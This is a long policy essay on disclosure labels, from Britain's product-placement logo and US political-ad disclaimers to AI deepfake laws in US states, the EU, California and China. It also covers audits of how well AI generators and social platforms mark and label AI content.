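Broadcasting has one advantage over the laboratory, which is repetition. Suppose an hour-long program has three advertising breaks, so that the logo appears five times, and that 8% of viewers look at it each time, as in the Dutch experiment. If each appearance is a fresh chance, the share who look at least once is

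1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%.

In Ofcom's 2016 survey, about 40% of the people who had noticed the logo knew what it meant. If 34% of the audience notice it during the program, about 14% (34% × 40%) both notice and understand it. If the same 8% look every time and everyone else always ignores it, the share is about 3% (8% × 40%). The true share is probably between the two, though the figures come from different countries and the Dutch logo stayed up for twice as long. Any effect on opinions of the brand has to come from this small group, and the experiments suggest that it would be slight even among people who had read a full-sentence disclosure.

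If a million people watch a program, between 30,000 and 140,000 of them might therefore know that an advertiser paid for something in it, and fewer will know which product it was.

### Whether the logo restrains producers

The best defense of the P is that it makes channels keep track of paid placements, which is useful whether or not viewers recognize the logo. To know whether to show it, a channel must ask its producers whether anybody paid for a product to appear, and it then has a record that compliance staff and the regulator can use. The rule is also clear enough that anyone with a recording and the contract can check whether the logo appeared when it should have. A producer who took a secret payment would be hiding it from the channel as well as from viewers.

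This argument is reasonable, and much of it would hold even if no viewer recognized the symbol, but it supports making producers report payments to channels. The channel could keep the same records and show viewers a sentence, or show them nothing. The logo itself should add the fear of embarrassment, but it causes little embarrassment when most of the audience either misses the P or doesn't understand it. A soap opera loses almost nothing by carrying a P, whereas Colgate would never have paid to tell viewers that its sandpaper was plexiglass.

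It is very hard to test whether the logo has discouraged placement. Placement in British-made programs became legal on the same day that the logo became compulsory, so there is no earlier period of legal but unlabeled placement to compare with. Violations are also hard to detect, because a viewer who does not recognize the logo is unlikely to complain that it is missing.

Ofcom's rulings show that a clearly labeled placement can still break the other rules. On February 18, 2025, a character in the soap opera *Hollyoaks* suddenly remembered that he had to check his ClearScore app because his son wanted a new laptop. ClearScore, a financial technology company, had paid for the reference. Wiggin's *Channel 4 held in breach of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code in Hollyoaks* describes the placement as clearly signaled to viewers. Channel 4 argued that the references suited the story and that ClearScore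 had no say in the script. Ofcom's *Hollyoaks, E4, 18 February 2025, 19:00* (2025) nevertheless found them promotional and unduly prominent. Unlike a disclaimer under the American hoax rule, the correct label was not a defense.

This arrangement is probably right, because some broadcasters treat a label as permission. NTV, a Bengali-language channel, let an accountant present a financial advice program that his own firm sponsored. When Ofcom objected, the channel offered to add the product placement logo in future, according to BizAsia's *NTV in breach over sponsorship rule*. The offer worried Ofcom because its code bans placement in consumer advice programs altogether, so adding the logo would not have made the program compliant.

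In another case, a viewer complained about an NTV magazine show that featured a body spray. BizAsia's *NTV rapped for product placement error* reports that the spray's logo was part of the show's title graphic, which appeared at the beginning and end and around the advertising breaks, the same points at which broadcasters must show the P. Viewers could already see that the program was advertising something, and adding a P would hardly have made it less promotional.

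The advantage of a small icon over a sentence is therefore mostly convenience. It takes up little of the picture and interrupts the drama less, so producers prefer it. Bowie suggests that British channels write "This programme contains Product Placement" instead, and notes that YouTube already tells viewers in words when a video includes paid promotion. Dutch and Polish broadcasters have shown that television can do this too. Britain could replace the P with that sentence, preferably shown for six seconds, without changing the reporting duties or the limits on prominence.

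## Political advertisements: from sponsor lines to AI disclaimers

American election ads carry two labels that identify who is behind them. A "Paid for by" line names the buyer, and in races for federal office the candidate also says something like "I'm Jane Smith, and I approve this message." More than half the states now also regulate how campaigns make their ads, mostly by requiring a notice when AI has made people appear to say or do things they never did.

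### The candidate's approval

The "paid for by" line comes from the same sponsorship identification law as the rules on company-made news. On television, a political sponsor's name must be at least 4% of the picture's height and stay on screen for at least four seconds. Stations also keep a public file of requests for political airtime for at least two years, so rivals and reporters can look up who bought what.

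Congress added the approval line in the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. In their television ads, candidates for federal office must state their approval on camera or in a voice-over with their picture on screen. Supporters hoped that candidates would attack each other less if they had to appear in their own attack ads, regardless of how viewers responded to the line.

The approval line does not seem to have discouraged attack ads, which became more common in presidential campaigns over the following decade. Other things changed too, notably the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which freed outside groups to spend heavily on ads that no candidate had to approve. The trend therefore doesn't prove that the line had no effect, but any restraint was too weak to notice.

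The approval line may even have helped candidates who ran attack ads. In *How Encouraging Niceness Can Incentivize Nastiness* (2018), Minah Jung and Clayton Critcher reported experiments in which adding the line improved people's opinion of ads attacking an opponent's policies. The legally required statement seems to lend such an ad some legitimacy, as if somebody had checked it, though nobody has and the candidate is only vouching for their own ad.

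### What a station may not refuse

A station that receives a dishonest ad from a candidate can do very little about it. The Communications Act forbids stations to censor candidates' ads and requires them to sell reasonable amounts of time to candidates for federal office. Suppose a Senate candidate delivers an ad in which an AI-generated version of the opponent confesses to taking a bribe. Even if the station knows the confession is fake, it can't cut the scene or reject the ad for being false. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that a person libeled in a candidate's ad can't sue the station for libel, because the station has no power to remove it.

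The ban on censorship protects only candidates. A station may refuse an ad from an outside group, and anyone the ad libels can sue the station for airing it. So a lawyer's letter about a fake confession might persuade a station to drop a group's ad but not a candidate's, even if the two ads are identical.

This limits what any labeling law can require of broadcasters. British channels are responsible for nearly everything they air because they can refuse to air it. An American station can't screen out candidates' ads, but it might still ask questions about them and add a notice.

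### The FCC's proposal

In July 2024 the FCC proposed to make stations do that. The text in the Federal Register (2024) covers ads by candidates and ads about political issues, on broadcast stations and on the channels that cable and satellite companies control. It has three steps:

1. When a station agrees to sell the time, it tells the buyer that ads with AI-generated content need a notice, and asks whether this ad has any.
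2. If the buyer says yes, the station airs the notice just before the ad or during it.
3. The station puts the same notice in its online political file.

The fixed wording was "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." Radio stations would read it aloud. Television stations could read it aloud or show it on screen, under the same minimums that apply to a sponsor's name: letters at least 4% of the picture height, shown for at least four seconds. At four words a second, a viewer needs a little over three seconds to read the 13 words, so four seconds is just enough for someone already looking at the screen. Read aloud, the notice would take about five seconds, or a sixth of a 30-second ad.

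A station would have fulfilled its duty to inquire by asking the buyer the question. It would not have had to examine the footage, so the plan depended on the buyer telling the truth. The FCC had not decided what a station should do if the buyer did not answer or if a credible outsider contradicted the answer, and it invited comments on both.

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), which represents stations, opposed the plan. According to Radio Online's *NAB Pans FCC's Proposed AI Disclaimer for Political Ads*, NAB chief legal officer Rick Kaplan argued that campaigns often use AI for routine jobs such as improving sound or picture quality, so a generic notice would make viewers suspicious of harmless ads without helping them spot deceptive ones.

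The broadcasters were right on this point, though Kaplan's examples are not the best ones. The FCC's definition covered images, audio or video that a machine had "generated", and cleaning up a real recording arguably falls outside it. The FCC gave a better example when it mentioned a campaign that uses AI to produce a candidate's message in several languages, in the candidate's own voice. That ad would have carried the same 13-word disclaimer as the fake bribery confession. The definition also referred to "computational technology", which might cover ordinary computer graphics.

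Kaplan also objected that the rule would apply to broadcasting but not to the internet, where he thought misleading AI ads were a much bigger problem. Campaigns might move their ads online, and viewers who saw an ad with the notice on television and without it on their phones might be confused. They could reasonably take the unlabeled version for the authentic one, another example of the implied truth effect. Stations had a commercial reason to worry about campaigns moving online, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. The FCC could not have fixed the problem itself, because it does not regulate online advertising.

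The law firm Pillsbury also saw potential for confusion because most state laws required notices only on deceptive AI content, while the FCC's rule would have applied to any AI-generated content. An ad might have needed two differently worded notices, leaving little room for its message.

The proposal also divided regulators along party lines. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, called it a last-minute change to the rules that echoed an initiative backed by the Democratic National Committee. At the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, the Republican Sean Cooksey said the plan intruded on his agency's jurisdiction. Newsday reports that his Democratic colleague Ellen Weintraub supported it because no single agency could deal with the whole problem.

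The FCC never put the rule into effect, and Carr now chairs the agency. No federal rule required AI disclaimers on political ads as of September 2026, according to *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. That was still true in late October, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

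### What the states require

States have moved much faster. In mid-2024, the FCC counted 11 with laws on political deepfakes. *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 31 by June 2026. Of those, 28 require disclosure. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas instead prohibit certain deepfakes, even if they are labeled.

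Louisiana and Maryland take very different approaches. Louisiana's June 2026 law requires a clear AI warning on certain campaign ads that falsely depict a candidate, but lets the ads keep running if they carry it. A violator who damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters faces a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The law doesn't cover candidates for federal office, so it requires no warning on a fake video of someone running for Congress.

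In Maryland, labeling a fake is not a defense. The state can punish a person who knowingly or recklessly uses a realistic fake to produce materially false information, with an intent such as influencing how somebody votes. The maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine and five years in prison. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, which prosecutors may find hard to prove. It doesn't define harm, and misleading people about a candidate is not automatically enough.

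Disclosure laws differ in other ways. Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a law firm's guide. Many laws apply only to campaigns, not to people who share videos on social media, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. FiftyPlusOne, a polling site, notes that in many states the restrictions begin only 60 or 90 days before an election.

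### California's laws in court

California passed three laws on AI and elections in 2024. AB 2355 requires political committees to put a disclaimer on ads that AI has generated or substantially altered. The disclaimer is an origin label, and WashU Law's *Political Media* gives its wording as "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." AB 2655 required large online platforms to block or label deceptive election content. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who distributed materially deceptive AI content about elections, but exempted satire that its maker had labeled.

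Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos under the name "Mr. Reagan", sued on the day the governor signed the laws. The platform X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the litigation, according to *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026), a triumphant account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls. Federal district judge John Mendez in Sacramento temporarily blocked AB 2839 about two weeks after it became law.

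In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws, for different reasons. *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rests on Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A state cannot override that protection, so he did not need to consider free speech.

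In *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025), the judge struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment, granting judgment to Kohls and the other creators. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections but held that the law was not the least restrictive way to pursue it. The law censored speech by exposing creators to lawsuits, and it compelled speech by making satirists label their jokes. The required label would have filled the whole screen on Kohls's video.

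The disclaimer requirement for political committees appears to have survived. It requires much less than AB 2839 did, because it applies to organizations that already have to put their names on their ads, and *Citizens United* upheld that kind of requirement. A state that wants its AI notice requirement to last would probably do best to attach the notice to the "paid for by" line and exempt comedians.

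Even that may not be safe. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's new deepfake law. Political action committees raise and spend money on elections, so campaign disclosure laws usually cover them.

### What a station has to know

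Broadcasters won a significant concession on California's election legislation, according to Radio World's *Thoughts on AI and the Law*, a column by Gregg Skall. They objected that they often can't tell how an ad was made and that federal law may oblige them to air it anyway. Legislators then made a station responsible only if it has "actual knowledge". The station must also adopt a policy on AI in political ads and communicate it to everyone who buys one.

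New York's law on synthetic performers protects stations in a similar way. But an actual knowledge standard gives a station a reason not to look closely. The quiz-show law of 1960 is stricter, because it also covers people who had good reason to suspect that a contest was rigged. It isn't obvious whether a complaint from the opposing campaign counts as actual knowledge under California's standard.

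Skall recommends asking advertisers to certify whether they used AI and, if so, that the ad carries a proper disclosure. He repeated the advice more urgently in October, as similar laws spread to other states (Skall (2026), in *Special Report*). A signed certificate would do much of what the FCC had proposed and would let the station show that it had asked about AI use.

### Who pays for the label

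Candidates have a good reason to dislike these notices. In *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates* (2024), Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed people ads from invented candidates, with or without disclaimers modeled on state laws. Viewers shown a disclaimer thought less of the candidate who had made the ad.

If the ad is a deceptive attack, this is a reasonable result, and lawmakers might be pleased with it. But disclosure triggers the damage to the candidate's reputation, so a candidate who hides their use of AI avoids that damage unless someone finds out.

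Suppose, using invented figures, that labeling an ad reduces a candidate's support by one percentage point, and being caught without the label before election day reduces it by five. A candidate who cares only about votes will leave the label off unless the chance of being caught in time is more than one in five. Exposure after the election loses no votes, so a regulator that takes four months to resolve a complaint gives this candidate little reason to label the ad.

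Fines do little to change this. Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 per ad on the Wesleyan Media Project's October list, and Louisiana's maximum fine of $2,000 is about 0.3% of that. The threat of prison is more serious, but a local prosecutor would have to bring a criminal case against a campaign, perhaps one whose candidate had just won.

The incentive to hide AI use is worst under a broad rule that also covers harmless uses. A small campaign that uses AI for a shot of a handshake because it can't afford a film crew must accept the same stigma as one that fabricates a confession. It can avoid the stigma by giving up AI or by not disclosing it, and not disclosing it is cheaper. A narrow rule that covers only deceptive content is fairer to the small campaign, but it requires deceptive campaigns to announce their deception, which they are very unlikely to do. They will either drop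 the ad or persuade themselves that nobody could be deceived.

The penalty may be smaller in real elections than in the experiment. Voters know an invented candidate only from the ad, but they may have supported or disliked a real one for years. Many would also miss a line of small print on their own televisions. Some political advertisers disclose their use of AI voluntarily. In 2023 the Republican National Committee ran an ad imagining the future after Joe Biden's reelection, with the notice "Built entirely with AI imagery." The label may have drawn attention to the ad, and it did the party little harm because nobody could mistake scenes of the future for news footage.

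### The 2026 midterms as a test

The elections of November 3, 2026 were the first national test of these laws. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, backed by more than $137 million in spending, up from less than $50,000 in 2024. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the videos had no AI disclosure. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the ads.

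The true share without disclosure was probably higher. The researchers find some AI ads by searching for disclaimers, which makes labeled ads easier to find than unlabeled ones. They also follow news reports and look for signs of AI in the ads they track, but they say they will miss some uses.

Disclosure did not improve as election day approached. In early September the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 164 ads, of which 69%, or about 113, had no disclaimer. By October at least 155 of the 220 had none. Of the 56 ads added in between, at least 41 or so were unlabeled, roughly three in four. The unlabeled ads in the September count accounted for 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 each, compared with $345,000 for each labeled ad.

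None of this measures how many campaigns broke the law. The September count doesn't either, as the Kansas Press Association article points out, and nobody seems to have checked the later list ad by ad. An unlabeled ad breaks a disclosure law only if it meets several conditions.

- **Place.** Nineteen states had no deepfake law in June, and three had bans instead of disclosure rules. AI ads aired in Kansas' Senate race and in a Missouri House race, and neither state requires disclosure, according to Higginbotham (2026), in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*.
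- **Date.** A 60-day window before November 3 opened on September 4, the day of Wesleyan's September count. All 164 ads on that list were already in circulation, and those that had stopped running by then fell outside any such window.
- **Office.** Louisiana's law exempts federal races, which include some of the most expensive contests.
- **Content.** Most state laws cover only deceptive depictions. Wesleyan's list also includes AI used in place of stock footage.

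As a rough illustration, suppose that the 155 unlabeled ads were spread evenly over the country, so that 28 in 50 ran in a state with a disclosure law, and that half of those were deceptive and half of the deceptive ones ran at the wrong time. Then about

155 × 0.56 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 22

of them broke a law. The two halves are guesses, and ads cluster in close races, so the real number could be several times larger or smaller. But the 70% figure plainly says more about how little the law requires than about how many campaigns defied it.

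Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran the best-known fake of the campaign, an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a fabricated speech about God and gender. Texas is one of the three states with a ban but no disclosure rule, so either the ad was illegal even with a label or it needed no label. Because a candidate for federal office ran the ad, television stations could not have refused it for being false.

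In a clearer case from New York, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, released a 43-second video in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and discredit themselves. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports that small text naming Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor stayed on screen throughout, but that nothing mentioned AI, even though state law requires that disclosure. The campaign evidently knew how to label an ad, but it used only the sponsor label, which has been routine for decades, and not the new AI label.

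*Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. Violations are easier to catch in election campaigns than in most of the broadcasters' cases, because every ad has an opponent who is watching closely and wants to complain. Detection is fairly good for fakes of a rival, whose own campaign knows what they never said, but much worse for an invented crowd or a fake street scene.

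In the first test of Oregon's disclosure law, the secretary of state investigated a joke video in which Jonathan Lockwood, a former congressional candidate, depicted political rivals in a series of outlandish AI scenes (VanderHart, 2026, *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*). A notice on such a video would add little to what viewers could see for themselves, and if the case reached court, the state would face the argument with which Kohls won in California.

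The most hopeful account comes from Michigan, which requires disclaimers on AI-generated political ads. Voters there saw absurd videos, including one in which a group of Republicans made puns on the name of Mike Cox, a candidate for governor. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican state representative, told Michigan Public (2026) that a realistic video could easily have shown the same people saying things that would have damaged their campaigns. He credits the law for the difference, but he co-sponsored it, and Michigan's campaigns may simply have preferred humor. Comparing Michigan with similar states that have no such law would provide better evidence, but someone would have to sort the ads by realism as well as by whether they carried a label.

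## The first AI labeling laws and how far they are obeyed

New York's rule on synthetic performers and the state election laws each cover one kind of advertisement. The European Union, California and China have laws that apply to AI-generated content much more broadly. The European and Californian requirements both took effect on August 2, 2026, so there are only four months of evidence on compliance with them. Much of that evidence comes from researchers and journalists who posted AI-generated images and videos to social media and checked whether a label appeared.

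### What Article 50 requires

The EU's labeling rules are in Article 50 of its Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 law. The article divides the work between the *provider*, the company that supplies an AI system under its own name, and the *deployer*, the person or body that uses it. When an advertising agency makes a commercial with an image generator, the company behind the generator is the provider and the agency is the deployer. Their duties are as follows:

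1. The provider must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video, audio and text that the system produces, so that software can detect their origin. Tools that only do standard editing, such as correcting spelling, are exempt.
2. The deployer must tell the audience when an image, video or audio clip is a deepfake. The provider's hidden mark is not enough, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools.
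3. The deployer must also label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.
4. The label must be clear, and people must get it no later than their first exposure to the content.

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deepfake must resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented woman can qualify. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not, and neither do mice arguing about cheese in a commercial. Content can count as a deepfake whether or not the deployer meant to fool anyone.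 Deployers must consider children, the elderly and others in the likely audience who are easy to fool.

The visible label is therefore a cross between an origin label and a harm label. It tells people only that AI made or altered the content, but it is required only if the content could deceive somebody. An advertiser may put a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape without a label, but must label an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is. The Commission's examples suggest that both invented floor-cleaner commercials would need a label in the EU, one for its synthetic woman and the other for its synthetic footage of a stain dissolving.

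Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in films, satire, games and other evidently creative works, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so ambiguous works do not qualify, and works that are both informative and creative fall under the ordinary rule. An AI-generated *Ghostwatch* would probably need the full label. Channel 4's AI presenter probably would too if the program were subject to EU law, and a disclosure in the closing moments would come too late.

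The guidelines also address the problem CBS had in 1938. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains that a single disclosure at the start is not enough if people are likely to miss the beginning, so the deployer should repeat it. Unlike the FCC's hoax rule, the guidelines do not recommend how often.

The exemption for text should cover most newspapers, since an editor normally reads each article and takes responsibility for it. A broadcaster must make disclosures because it is responsible for its programs, but a publisher can avoid the label by accepting responsibility for the text. This is reasonable if editors actually review the articles, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an editor checked an AI-written article or only glanced at it.

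A much larger gap is that people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way have no duty to label anything. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The exemption covers someone who fakes a politician's confession out of spite and for no money, but not an influencer who regularly earns money from such videos.

Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks to elections, public security and the like. It lists prominent labels on deceptive images as one possible measure, though platforms may choose others. That provision covers images made with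 any technology, so it would cover ITV's video-game helicopter, which the AI Act would not.

The deployers' duties have applied since August 2, 2026, and deepfakes generated before that date need no label. Systems already on the market had until December 2, a deadline that has only just passed, to start marking their output. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe €300 million, far more than any American broadcaster faces for a missing disclosure, though no authority appears to have imposed such a fine yet.

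### The voluntary code and its icon

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how to mark and label content, which Article 50 does not specify. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, and the European Commission published it on June 10, 2026. It has one section for providers and one for deployers.

Providers who sign the code generally agree to combine several kinds of mark, because no single technique is good enough. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) lists digitally signed metadata, which travels with the file, and an invisible watermark, which is part of the picture or sound. Providers must also offer detectors, usually free of charge. Detecting AI content after somebody has removed the marks is optional, because the code's drafters considered the methods too immature.

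Deployers who sign agree to use an EU-designed icon, which has three variants, or an equivalent label. The law itself does not require the icon. Without words, the icon may mean as little to most people as the British P.

Signing the code does not prove compliance, but it makes compliance easier to show. Authorities will mainly check whether a signatory is following the code, and they may reduce its fine if it has tried to follow it. A company that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and European Commission guidance says that different national authorities will assess these companies case by case.

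The European Commission (2026) listed 266 organizations as signatories as of November 18. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, including 56 that had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Midjourney, the voice generator ElevenLabs, TikTok and the company behind the chatbot Grok are not on the list. The deployers include advertising agencies, Greek and Lithuanian news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Few of these deployers were likely to pass off a fake speech as real, so the number of signatories is weak evidence that deceptive content will be labeled.

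### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes three duties. The company must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the system and the date in every image, video and audio clip. It must let users add a visible disclosure. It must provide a free public detector that recognizes its own system's output.

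The visible label is therefore voluntary. A user who wants to deceive people will presumably decline it, and the law relies on the hidden disclosure to identify what that user posts. The act also doesn't cover text, which is hard to mark without annoying people who write with AI. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reports that many people were upset when Anthropic explained in August how it watermarks text, although Google seems to have been doing something similar already.

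California goes further than the EU in regulating distributors. From January 1, 2027, social media platforms, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must check the content they distribute for origin data, tell users when the data shows that AI made or substantially altered something, and let users inspect the data. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) adds that websites offering AI models for download may not knowingly supply generators that fail to make the required disclosures. From 2028, new cameras and phones must embed a hidden record in genuine photographs by default. If such records become common, a photograph without one may eventually raise suspicion.

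Only public authorities can sue. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A company that went a year without a detector would owe about $1.8 million if a court treated that as one violation a day. This is nearly three times the FCC's ceiling for a continuing violation, but it is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The penalty would be much larger if a court counted every unmarked image as a violation.

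Other states are copying California's law. Utah has a similar one, and Washington's takes effect in February 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. When California's rules took effect, the legislature was considering a bill, SB 1000, that would have extended them to small generators and dropped the visible label option.

China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, are more demanding. AI services must add both visible labels and metadata, and platforms must check what users upload. If a platform finds the metadata, it labels the item as AI-generated. If it finds none but the user reports using AI, or the platform detects other traces of it, it labels the item as possible or suspected AI-generated content. These weaker labels are a sensible way to handle uncertain detection. Chinese platforms must also verify their users' identities,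 so the authorities can find the person behind an account more easily than in Europe or the United States. This also puts anyone who criticizes the government at greater risk.

### Whether AI companies mark their output

Before the labeling laws took effect, most image generators did not do what the laws now require. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used systems and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38%) and adequate deepfake labels in only four (8%).

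The best-known companies now do much better. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool could make both, so they got 17 files. Fifteen carried machine-readable signs of AI. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark. The researchers ran the test on September 21, when older systems still had more than two months to comply with EU law. The earlier study covered many smaller generators, though, and nobody seems to have checked those again.

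Companies are further behind on detectors. In August, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies with enough users to fall under the California law. Seven appeared to have no public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized every test image from its own generator. This should be easy, since a company knows exactly what mark it has put in its own files. If one of the seven still had no detector in early December, it would face more than $600,000 in penalties, at $5,000 a day, if the state sued.

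### What happens when a file reaches a platform

A hidden mark tells viewers nothing unless the platform detects it and displays a label. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved.

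In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and also uploaded the eight videos among them to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
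| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |

Instagram's large improvement is hard to interpret because the two tests used different generators, and Indicator found that even the device used for uploading could affect the result. Seventeen files from one account are also a small sample. But all three platforms that appear in both tests did better in the second, so some of the improvement is probably real. The new laws may have contributed, though YouTube had already introduced an additional detection system in May.

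Excluding Luma's two files, which had no machine-readable mark, the platforms labeled 34 of the 52 marked uploads, or 65%, even though marked content should have been the easiest to recognize. TikTok did not label either file from OpenAI, although the researchers could identify both with all four of their detection methods.

Part of the problem is that companies mark AI-generated content in different ways. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, Meta AI records an image's origin in a standard metadata field. In the March audit, Instagram, which Meta also owns, recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Under the EU code, companies should make their marks work together, and providers have until February 2027 to introduce a common way to detect watermarks.

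When the researchers downloaded their posts again, the platforms had also removed most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. TikTok consistently added a new signal to record its own label, but the other platforms largely did not. Someone who saves an AI video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore remove most of its signals unintentionally. According to IBC, Ofcom found in 2025 that basic edits can often remove invisible watermarks too.

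### Deepfakes that real people posted

Test uploads measure how well platforms handle content when the uploader leaves the marks in place. To see what ordinary users encounter, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts from the same four platforms at the end of August. Most of their search terms related to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and some related to AI itself. Three of the researchers then applied the Commission's test for deepfakes to a random sample of 500 posts.

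The 400 sampled posts from the risk-related searches included 43 deepfakes, 14 of which carried a platform's label. That is 33%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views, so the unlabeled ones were probably widely seen too. They included invented war footage, and some were short segments inside longer compilations.

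The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it. They examined five posts at length and found no such signs, yet all five carried an AI label. At least some platforms could evidently identify AI content that trained observers could not, so the count probably omits the most convincing unlabeled fakes.

This does not mean that two-thirds of these posters broke the law. The sample included posts from as far back as August 2023, and Article 50 had applied for less than a month. Many posters may have been private individuals, who are exempt, and the platforms had no specific duty to label anything. As with the election ads, the law allows much AI-generated content to go unlabeled.

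Some labels are also hard to find. On Instagram, 60% of the AI labels were directly visible, while the rest appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open. On YouTube, 82% were visible. This may be one reason so few people report seeing labels. IBC reports that in a survey Ofcom published in 2025 with its paper on deepfakes, 85% of British adults supported AI labels on online platforms, but only 34% had ever seen one, though some may have forgotten labels they saw.

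### Advertisers

Advertisers have the worst record of all, though they should be the easiest group to regulate. They are professionals, so the personal exemption does not cover them, and an advertisement is of little use if nobody can connect it with a company. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake-detection software, examined advertisements by 509 brands on Facebook and Instagram. It flagged 3,379 files, or one in 11, as containing AI media and found that only two of those disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*).

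The vendor benefits if people think undisclosed AI is widespread, and its software must make some mistakes. The software scanned about 37,000 files, so if it wrongly flagged even 1% of the genuine ones, more than 300 of the 3,379 flagged files would be false alarms. Many of the others would not need a label. About 30% were not meant to look real, and an AI-generated background behind a real product is usually exempt. Advertisers may also have generated some of the files before August.

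Even so, if only one flagged file in 20 legally required a disclosure, there should have been about 170 disclosures, but there were only two. Either the law covers very few of these advertisements or hardly any advertisers are following it. The brands had little to fear from private complaints, because shoppers cannot tell that a kitchen or a smiling customer is synthetic, and even a suspicious rival would need software to prove it.

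### Deezer's alternative

The French music service Deezer runs its own detector on new tracks instead of relying on uploaders to disclose AI use. It labels tracks that are fully AI-generated and stops recommending them. Deezer has reported receiving tens of thousands of such tracks a day, a large share of its new uploads. They accounted for only 1–3% of listening, and in 2025 up to 85% of that listening was fraudulent, which usually means that someone used automated accounts to collect royalties.

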